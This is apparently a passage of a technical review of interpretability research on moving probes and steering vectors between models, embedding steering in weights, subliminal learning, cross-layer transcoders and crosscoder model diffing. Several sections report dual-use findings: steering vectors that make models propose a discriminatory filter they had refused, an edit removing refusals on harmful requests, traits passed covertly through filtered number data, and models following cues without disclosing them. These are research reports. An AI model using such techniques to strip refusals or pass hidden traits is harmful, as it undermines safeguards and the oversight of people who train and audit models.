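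Sadeghi and Becker made the most direct comparison between moving probes and moving steering vectors across model families. For truthfulness and sentiment, moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Moved steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and this percentage was lower than the one for probes in 11 of 12 cases.

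The difference is partly an artefact of AUROC, which changes little when the two classes are already well separated. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes, and by that measure they did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. The maps may also cause some of the loss in steering. Sadeghi and Becker fitted them on neutral text, where the maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variation, compared with only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

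In two cases, a sentiment vector moved into Gemma had a cosine similarity of about zero or slightly below with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet it still had about 70% of its effect. Cosine similarity with the model's own vector can therefore be a misleading test of whether a moved vector works.

### Much larger gaps in size

Bello and colleagues ask how different two models can be before linear transfer stops working. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved directions associated with harmful tool calls from models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to related models with 14, 27 and 70 billion. The moved directions changed the larger models' behaviour, even though the maps were fitted only on benign inputs and the activations passed through just 256 principal components. In one test, a user asked Ministral 3 14B to exclude trainees who came from public schools and poor neighbourhoods.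 The model refused without steering, but proposed the filter when steered with either its own direction or one moved from the 8B model.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also finds that a low-rank linear map is often enough. Its transfers worked best when the target model already had a weak form of the ability, and much less well when the ability was largely absent. This fits the idea that a transferred direction mostly amplifies something the larger model already computes.

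*VERS* (2026) covers the largest gap in model size, moving a steering direction from Qwen3 1.7B to models as large as Qwen3 235B. At every size tested, the direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, although its strength had to be tuned for each model. *VERS* also uses a tool, trained on the 1.7B model, that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variation in the 1.7B model's activations, but only 33% to 39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

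This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that reading transferred better than steering, because their probes had to recover only one distinction, while the tool in *VERS* has to recover the whole activation, including whatever the small model cannot represent. Its descriptions of the larger models also contained only a small signal specific to those models. An auditor who relied on them could get a plausible account of features the two models share and learn almost nothing about what the larger one has added.

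## Reusing steering vectors in related models

Models trained from the same base mostly keep its coordinates, so researchers can take a steering vector from one and add it to another without first fitting a map between them. Sweeney's sentiment vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect when moved this way between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its maths version. Whether a moved vector works also depends on the prompt format, the task, and any further training the receiving model has had.

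### Vectors trained on maths problems

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning. They froze a model's weights, added a vector, initially all zeros, to the output of every layer, and adjusted the vectors by rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% from training all of the model's weights.

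They then swapped the vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of each model, and measured the normalised gain:

gain = (score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors help as much as the recipient's own, 0 means they don't help, and a negative gain means they lower the score. For example, the base Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.5% with no vectors, 22.7% with its own and 9.0% with those of the instruction-tuned version, so the gain is (9.0 − 0.5)/(22.7 − 0.5), or 0.38.

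| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base → maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct → maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Maths → instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Ten of the 14 transfers had gains between 0.28 and 0.74, so borrowed vectors typically gave about 30% to 70% of the improvement from the recipient's own vectors. These percentages measure improvement in accuracy, not how much of a vector's meaning survived. The improvement from a model's own vectors also varies a lot. The gain of −0.34 was a drop of only one percentage point, because the 7B instruct model gained only three points from its own vectors.

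Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's benefit. The swapped sets had vectors at every layer, so this probably doesn't explain all of their effect. But a vector that gets a model to start its answer well could help a related model without transferring any mathematical ability.

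The Llama result also depended on the prompt format. The instruct model's gain of 0.74 came from using the base model's plain-text format. With a chat template, the base model's vectors barely changed the instruct model's score (11.7%, compared with 11.8% without them), while the instruct model's own vectors raised it to 26.1%. Vectors trained on the instruct model with this template didn't help the base model either.

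### Vectors from before and after training

A steering vector can also be computed from the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took the average activation of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted the base model's average on the same prompts, none of which contained a hint about the answer, and added the difference to the base model. On new questions with a hint, the steered base model followed the hint 87% to 88% of the time, depending on the layer. The rate was about 18% with a random vector of about the same length, the same as with no steering.

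Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a similar shift in activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Researchers can learn what the fine-tuning was about by examining this shift or using it as a steering vector.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors transfer across a much longer stretch of training. They took vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy from publicly released intermediate checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Even these early vectors steered the finished chat model, although vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better.

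The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. This is far above chance, but it means that an early vector of length 1 has a component of length about 0.3 along the final vector and a component of length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 at right angles to it. The smaller component may produce most of the steering effect, or the chat model may also respond to the larger one. Steering with each component separately would show which is true.

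Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the persona and later training only adjusts how strongly it shows. The steering results support this for the early direction's effect on the model's output. They don't show that it is still active on the same text in the finished model, so they don't justify using it to monitor that model.

A vector can also have side effects that don't show up in a single score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

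### The setting of use

A change of task can matter as much as a change of model. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and moved vectors between types of question. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip from an unethical insider. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The study's main vectors are the difference between mean activations for responses that mention the cue and responses that don't.

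Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. It raised the share of that model's responses mentioning the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but by only 6 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

When a steering vector was moved to a new setting, its effect depended mostly on the new setting. Across all three models, the correlation between a moved vector's effect and that of a vector made in the new setting was 0.87 for moves between cues and 0.97 for moves between datasets. The correlation with the moved vector's effect in its original setting was only 0.11 and 0.22, respectively. Some vectors that had no effect in their original setting worked in another.

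The high correlations are partly inflated because both measurements used the same questions and the same unsteered responses. Using separate halves of the questions lowered them to 0.41 and 0.75, but halving the samples also added noise. After correcting for this noise, both correlations were consistent with 1, although the estimate for cues was imprecise. The steering layer also differed between settings, so some of the apparent effect of the dataset could be due to the layer.

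The source may matter so little because the vectors all contain a common feature for mentioning cues, or because some settings are so sensitive that almost any vector makes the model mention the cue. Random vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments didn't include them.

On MMLU, steering made 29% of Gemma-3 12B's responses start mentioning the professor and only 3% stop, which an undirected disturbance would be unlikely to do. On GPQA, 22% started and 16% stopped, so much of the effect there could be undirected.

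Cosine similarity didn't predict which vectors would work. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but had little effect on two of the three datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from a set of reasoning puzzles had a similarity of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, but still worked on MMLU.

Nguyen and colleagues also made vectors by directly optimising them to produce responses that mention the cue. These were almost at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors at the same layer but had similar effects. This is possible because a later layer can respond equally to two vectors at right angles. For example, a layer with the weight vector (1, 1) responds equally to (2, 0) and (0, 2). But when Sinii and colleagues trained new maths vectors at right angles to earlier ones, each new vector worked less well than the last.

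The source of a vector can still affect how well it steers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. This substantially changed how often steering succeeded, and the best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the target behaviour. The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues changed the cue or dataset but always contrasted the same two behaviours.

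### Steering built into the weights

Developers can also build a steering direction into a model's weights before release, but users may then fine-tune the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects the edit and the steered behaviour.

One of their edits made answers shorter. They found a direction d, of length 1, by comparing activations on prompts with and without an instruction to be brief. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

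W′ = W + a d dᵀW

A matrix that previously output the vector h now outputs h + a d(d·h), which multiplies the component along d by 1 + a. The strength a varied by layer.

They then trained all the weights of five edited models on 262,144 ordinary questions with example answers, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. They didn't choose these examples to counteract the edit. To measure how much of the behaviour remained, they calculated

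preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − length with the edit)

The table gives average answer lengths in tokens. All the test prompts asked for a brief answer, including those given to the original models.

| Model | Original | With the edit | After training | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
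| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

The length of dᵀW measures how strongly a matrix W writes along d. The recovery ratio is the share of the edit's change in this length that training reversed. For example, if the edit raises the length from 10 to 15 and training lowers it to 14.995, the ratio is 0.005/5, or 0.1%. In the brevity experiments with supervised fine-tuning, the ratio never exceeded 0.1%.

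The edit was almost intact in all five models, but its apparent effect remained in the three Llama models and disappeared in SOLAR. This can happen because training can change how later layers use the extra activation along d. Suppose the edit adds 2 along d, and a later layer multiplies this by a weight of 1 and adds the result to the score for ending the answer. If training changes that weight to 0, the edit still adds 2 along d but no longer shortens the answer.

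However, another possible explanation for the SOLAR result is that supervised fine-tuning made the model's answers longer in general, and they would be even longer without the edit. Glass and colleagues don't report how fine-tuning changed answer length in models without the edit.

Their experiment on refusal does include this control. Removing or weakening the refusal direction cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. The same fine-tuning then raised it to 61%, compared with 94% in models that were fine-tuned but not edited. The edit therefore lost much, but not all, of its effect, even though training reversed less than 2% of the edit itself in every model. About 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals, which probably contributed to the return of refusals. When Glass and colleagues instead trained the edited models with reinforcement learning on different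 data, both behaviours remained almost unchanged.

Training changed what the matrices wrote along d 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along a random direction. But in the models where Glass and colleagues could compare this change directly with the original pattern of weights, the two were almost at right angles, so the change didn't restore what the edit had removed. The researchers didn't identify how the behaviour returned or test whether steering along d again would suppress it. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier version for an ICLR 2026 workshop, also found that the edit survived even where the behaviour largely returned. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

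### Subliminal learning

Training can also copy a steering direction from one model into another, even when the training data seems unrelated. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's unrelated outputs. They told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls.

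Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector. In their main experiments, teacher and student start as the same model. They give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats", then fine-tune the student with LoRA on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. They filter out any sequence that refers to the trait.

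They compare two average shifts in activation on the same prompts:

v_teacher = average of [h(reference, cat instruction) − h(reference, neutral instruction)]

Δhₙ = average of [h(student after n steps, neutral instruction) − h(reference, neutral instruction)]

Empirical activation similarity measures alignment as the cosine similarity between v_teacher and Δhₙ, averaged over layers. It rose steadily during training but stayed at about 0.1 for control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction.

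Since all the vectors come from prompts about numbers, they might be similar for reasons unrelated to the trait. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the part common to all traits. Each student's vector still closely matched its own teacher's, while its similarity to other teachers' vectors was mostly near zero.

They also tested whether the vectors cause the trait:

- Adding the student's learned vector to the reference model made it express the trait much more often.
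- Resetting the student's activations along that vector to the reference model's values removed more than half of the trait.
- Removing v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely stopped students from learning the trait.
- Steering a teacher with v_teacher, without giving it the instruction, produced numbers that did pass on the trait.

Numbers could carry a preference for cats from a teacher model to a student. Suppose that adding v_teacher makes a model name cats when asked about animals, and also makes it write 7 after 3 slightly more often. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the extra 7s. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher can predict those 7s better by learning the same vector, which also makes it prefer cats. In an unrelated model, the direction for cats might affect different digits, so training on the 7s wouldn't push the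 model towards that direction.

This would explain why a shared starting model matters so much. When Qwen2.5-7B taught a copy of itself, the student named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. For students of four other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Numbers didn't pass on the preference between OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction.

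Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. Students learned these vectors, but when a vector had little effect on the teacher's ordinary text, the student picked up no visible trait. High alignment therefore shows that the student has learned the teacher's direction, but the effect of that direction still depends on the model's weights.

In Qwen, the vector accounts for only part of the student's preference for cats. Adding it to the reference model didn't reproduce the full preference, and removing it from the student left some of the preference. In three models, traits passed to the student when it was trained using LoRA with the Adam optimiser, but not when all its weights were trained.

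## Following one feature across layers with cross-layer transcoders

Researchers often find a direction at one layer and use it at another, where it can stop working even though the model is the same. The direction for a feature such as "French text" often changes after the layer that first computes it, even though all layers share one residual stream. Cross-layer transcoders, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2024 and 2025, are dictionaries that allow for this change. Each latent has one vector for detecting the feature and a separate vector for writing to its own layer and each later one.

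### Why the direction turns

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, measured how feature directions change across layers, using a crosscoder trained on every layer of an 18-layer model. In a crosscoder, a feature is the same at two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. Most features' directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still changed a lot, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes most residual-stream features as relatively unchanged across layers. Both findings can be true if directions change only slightly at each layer and those changes add up.

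MLPs probably cause some of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the activations before one MLP and on that MLP's output. Many features appeared in both places, but their directions in the two places were only weakly correlated on average. The MLP seems to write these features in a different direction without changing what they represent.

A layer might write something that is already in the stream for two reasons. First, the stream tends to get longer as layers add to it, and normalisation then shrinks everything in proportion. A French component of length 2 is a fifth of an activation of length 10 but only a twentieth of one of length 40, so later layers have to amplify the component if it is to keep its influence. Second, several layers may compute one feature together, each supplying part of it.

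### One detector, several written vectors

A transcoder imitates an MLP, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. The per-layer kind, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), reads an MLP's input and predicts the same MLP's output from a few active latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the cross-layer version. Let xₖ be the residual stream at layer k, aₖ the activations of the latents that read there, and yₙ the output of the MLP at layer n. Then

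aₖ = σ(W_enc(k) xₖ)

ŷₙ = W_dec(1→n) a₁ + W_dec(2→n) a₂ + … + W_dec(n→n) aₙ

where σ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The prediction for layer n therefore uses latents from layer n and all earlier layers. Training minimises

Σₙ ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The second sum is over all latents, wᵢ is the concatenation of all the vectors latent i writes, and λ and c are constants.

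Suppose a latent for French text reads at layer 1 with the vector (1, 0) and the stream there is (2, 5), so its activation is 2. The table shows what the latent adds at layer 1 and at two later layers.

| Layer | Written vector | Added to the stream | Running total | Cosine similarity with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) | (4, 8) | 0.45 |

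A single encoder vector determines when the latent is active, so its input role stays the same throughout. By the end of layer 3, however, the direction for French is 63 degrees from the original one. Three separate SAEs might well learn three different latents for it.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to draw attribution graphs. Such a graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from a source latent to a target latent has the strength

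a × (d₁·J₁e + d₂·J₂e + …)

where a is the source's activation, dₙ is the vector it writes at layer n, and e is the vector that detects the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last one before the target's. The matrix Jₙ accounts for how attention and normalisation carry what layer n writes to the target's layer and token. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, draw the same kind of graph with per-layer transcoders, which leave only one term in the sum.

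Attention and normalisation are nonlinear, so no single matrix can describe them on all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they take on the prompt being studied. They also leave out paths through other MLPs, because the graph already has latents for those. The edges into a latent then add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

One latent's effect on another can depend on the prompt. Suppose a latent for "answer in French" reads at layer 3, at the last token, with the vector (1, 1) and a threshold of 1. By then the French latent has written (1, 0) and (1, 1), which sum to (2, 1). The dot product with (1, 1) is 3, and multiplying by the French latent's activation of 2 gives 6. But an attention head first has to copy the French latent's output from the French word to the last token. If the head gives that word an attention weight of 0.5 and normalisation divides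 by 2, the "answer in French" latent receives 6 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.5 and becomes active. In a longer prompt, the attention weight might be 0.1 and the divisor 3. The "answer in French" latent then receives 6 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.2 and stays off, although the French latent's activation and vectors are the same.

Real graphs also depend on the prompt. In a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas activated latents that promote "Austin", and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers describe such graphs as execution traces, which show how a model handled one input but not the general procedure it follows.

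Freezing attention also hides part of a latent's output role. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attends to it. The model presumably does so because the name followed "Aunt". A latent that mainly affects where heads attend would look unimportant in any of these graphs.

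### Weights that hold on every prompt

Without attention and normalisation, the calculation reduces to the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is 3 on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. It looks like a good candidate for the part of a latent's output role that belongs to the latent itself.

Most virtual weights are hard to interpret. Some come from accidental overlaps between unrelated latents, and even a large weight has no effect if the two latents are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the most extreme positive weights (above the 99.9999th percentile) connected latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

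One remedy is to multiply the virtual weight V by a measure of how often the source s is active along with the target t:

V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a body of text. Ranked this way, the connections of a latent that promotes names of games made much more sense. But the ranking now depends on the text as well as the weights, and some pairs rank high despite a tiny virtual weight. Restricting the analysis to latents active on 10,000 two-digit addition problems also made most connections interpretable, and this too works by choosing the text. The weight itself is the same everywhere, but we can't tell what it contributes to the model's behaviour without saying which inputs we have in mind.

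### Discovery or product of the training objective

A latent that spans ten layers might correspond to something in the model, or it might just be an easy way to meet the training objective. The main argument for the first interpretation is how much simpler the graphs become. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents at layer 1.

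Ameisen and colleagues report replacement and completeness scores for example graphs of both kinds, built from dictionaries with 10 million latents. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than errors. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly explained.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
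|---|---|---|
| Average path length from tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones on GPT-2 with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically better. They leave open the question of what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

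Short paths are weak evidence, however, because the sparsity penalty favors them. Suppose four layers each write a vector of length 1 for the same concept, with an activation of 1 and c = 0.5. Four separate latents have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.85. A single latent that writes all four vectors has ‖w‖ = √4 = 2, so its penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Training therefore favors the single latent whenever it predicts the MLP outputs about as well, which it can do even when the layers do quite different things.

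For example, suppose the MLP at layer 1 writes "Copenhagen", and the MLP at layer 2 reads this and writes "Denmark". In ordinary text the second step always follows from the first, so a latent at layer 1 can learn to write both. Its predictions are perfect, but it skips the step from city to country. Ameisen and colleagues noticed something like this in the Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction. They acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

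We could settle such a case by deleting "Copenhagen" from the output of layer 1 and recomputing layer 2. If "Denmark" disappears from layer 2's output, layer 2 was using layer 1's output, and a latent that reads only the input to layer 1 has the wrong causal structure. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* mostly don't test this. They change a latent's contributions at several layers together and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so the change at layer 1 can't affect what layer 2 computes.

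Those interventions test effects in later layers, with mixed results. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the model and its frozen replacement, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Cosine similarities were broadly the same for per-layer transcoders.

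There is also evidence that the objective isn't the whole explanation. The crosscoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained on all layers had a different penalty, which added up the lengths of the written vectors. Four vectors of length 1 then cost the same whether they belong to one latent or four. Many latents still had sizeable vectors at most or all layers. (Merging does still save space in a dictionary of limited size, so some incentive remained.)

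In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found that latents from the same layer explained most of each MLP's output for tokens that represent small image patches. In the same models, many earlier layers contributed to the output for the token that summarises the whole image. If the training objective alone made features span many layers, we would expect long spans for both kinds of token.

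Reconstruction errors limit all of these conclusions. The largest dictionaries in *Circuit Tracing* left 11.5% of the variation unexplained in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. Public dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B leave about 20% to 30% unexplained, according to *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026). When a dictionary replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. A feature may therefore continue, or change, in a part of the computation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

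Better scores would not prove that the latents are real, either. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Where one feature ends and the next begins also depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, and larger dictionaries had narrower latents.

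### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Training an SAE on a single layer does not reward it for finding features that span layers, so similar latents in SAEs at neighbouring layers are more independent evidence that a feature persists. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) looked for such latents in Gemma 2 in *Mechanistic Permutability*. They paired the latents of two layers one to one, minimising the total squared difference between the paired latents' encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors.

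They first had to correct for the growth of the stream. If a latent has a threshold of 2 at one layer and its counterpart has a threshold of 6 at the next, the counterpart typically contributes about three times as much, even if both written vectors have length 1. Multiplying each written vector by its latent's threshold, and dividing the detecting vector by the same threshold, makes the written vectors' lengths reflect this difference without changing the SAE's output. The correction improved the matches.

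A language model then made about 1,600 comparisons between the descriptions of paired latents, covering 100 chains of matches across 16 layers. It rated almost no pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Between layers 19 and 20, closely matched vectors tended to belong to latents with similar meanings. The rate at which paired latents were active together followed a similar pattern across layers but never fell to zero. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which makes their descriptions unreliable, and the early SAEs also differ a lot in how many latents are active at once.

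The method looks for similar vectors, so a failed match doesn't show that a feature has ended. In the worked example, the same latent writes vectors at right angles at layers 1 and 3, and this method would probably not pair them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether latents write similar vectors and whether they are active together can disagree completely as criteria, even for SAEs at the same layer that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can write identical vectors but never be active together, as when one covers French news and the other French poetry, and latents that are always active together can write vectors at right angles.

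They also relate both criteria to the latents' effects on the output. If a fixed linear map M carries the layer's activations to the output, then

similarity of effects = similarity of activations × cosine similarity of Md₁ and Md₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the written vectors. In a real transformer no single M works for every prompt, so two latents may be interchangeable on one prompt and have different effects on another.

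## Comparing base and fine-tuned models with shared feature dictionaries

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, so researchers don't have to match separately trained dictionaries. The activations can come from different layers, as in the previous section, or from the same layer of a base model and a chat model. In the second case, called model diffing, researchers aim to list the features that fine-tuning added, removed or left unchanged.

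### One activation, two written vectors

Let h_base and h_chat be the two models' activations at the same layer and token. The crosscoder reads both and computes a single activation for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(rⱼ·h_base + sⱼ·h_chat + tⱼ)

Here rⱼ and sⱼ are the vectors that detect the latent in each model, tⱼ is an offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each activation using separate written vectors, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out a constant offset,

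ĥ_base = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

ĥ_chat = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the crosscoder has no use for the base vector, and its length should fall to zero. The relative norm score measures this:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

A latent scores 0 if it writes only in the base model, 1 if it writes only in the chat model, and 0.5 if its decoder vectors in the two models are equally long. A latent whose vector has length 2 in the base model and 5 in the chat model scores 0.8. The usual cutoffs are 0 to 0.1 for base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 for shared, and 0.9 to 1 for chat-only.

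Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a shared dictionary of one million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents, most of them hard to interpret. Each shared latent had one vector per model, and the two nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

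### How the training penalty creates false differences

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) to the loss for every latent. Summing the two lengths encourages latents to belong to one model. Suppose the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1. Setting the base vector to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the same change would lower that length by only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005.

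*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a concept shared by both models seem to exist only in the chat model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the concept has a strength of 2 in the base model and 5 in the chat model. If the loss is the squared error plus 4 for each unit of length, the best base length b minimises

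(2 − b)² + 4b

The minimum is at b = 0 and the best chat length is 3, so the latent's score is 1 instead of 0.8. The base model still represents the concept, but that representation now appears only in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept between different latents. As with the crosscoder trained on all layers, the L1 penalty is the same whether two decoder vectors belong to one latent or to two. A base-only and a chat-only latent for French, both active on the same text, therefore incur the same penalty as one shared latent and reconstruct the activations equally well.

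BatchTopK training reduces both problems. It keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize length, so keeping a small but useful base vector doesn't increase the loss. Splitting French between two latents uses two of the k places instead of the one a shared latent would use.

### Latent scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. This multiple is the β that minimises the sum, over tokens, of

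‖β fⱼ cⱼ − h_base‖²

They calculate the same quantity for the chat model and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it about equally.

Repeating the calculation with two other targets distinguishes the two errors. The reconstruction ratio, νʳ, uses each model's reconstruction in place of its activations. The error ratio, νᵋ, uses what the other latents fail to reconstruct. Decoupling raises νʳ because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, while shrinkage raises νᵋ because no latents reconstruct it there, which leaves the concept in the error.

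In this small example, the latent has an activation of 1 on ten tokens, its chat vector has length 1, and the chat model represents the concept with strength 5 on all ten. In the decoupled case, the base model represents the concept with strength 5 on only seven of the tokens, which makes β_base 3.5. The last two rows ignore shrinkage.

| Case | β for base activations | β for base reconstruction | β for base error | νʳ | νᵋ |
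|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunk | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Decoupled | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shared | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

(In the last row, the base error is 5 because the calculation leaves out the latent's own contribution.)

### What survived in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The last two rows of the table compare the latents with the highest relative norm scores in each crosscoder.

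| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
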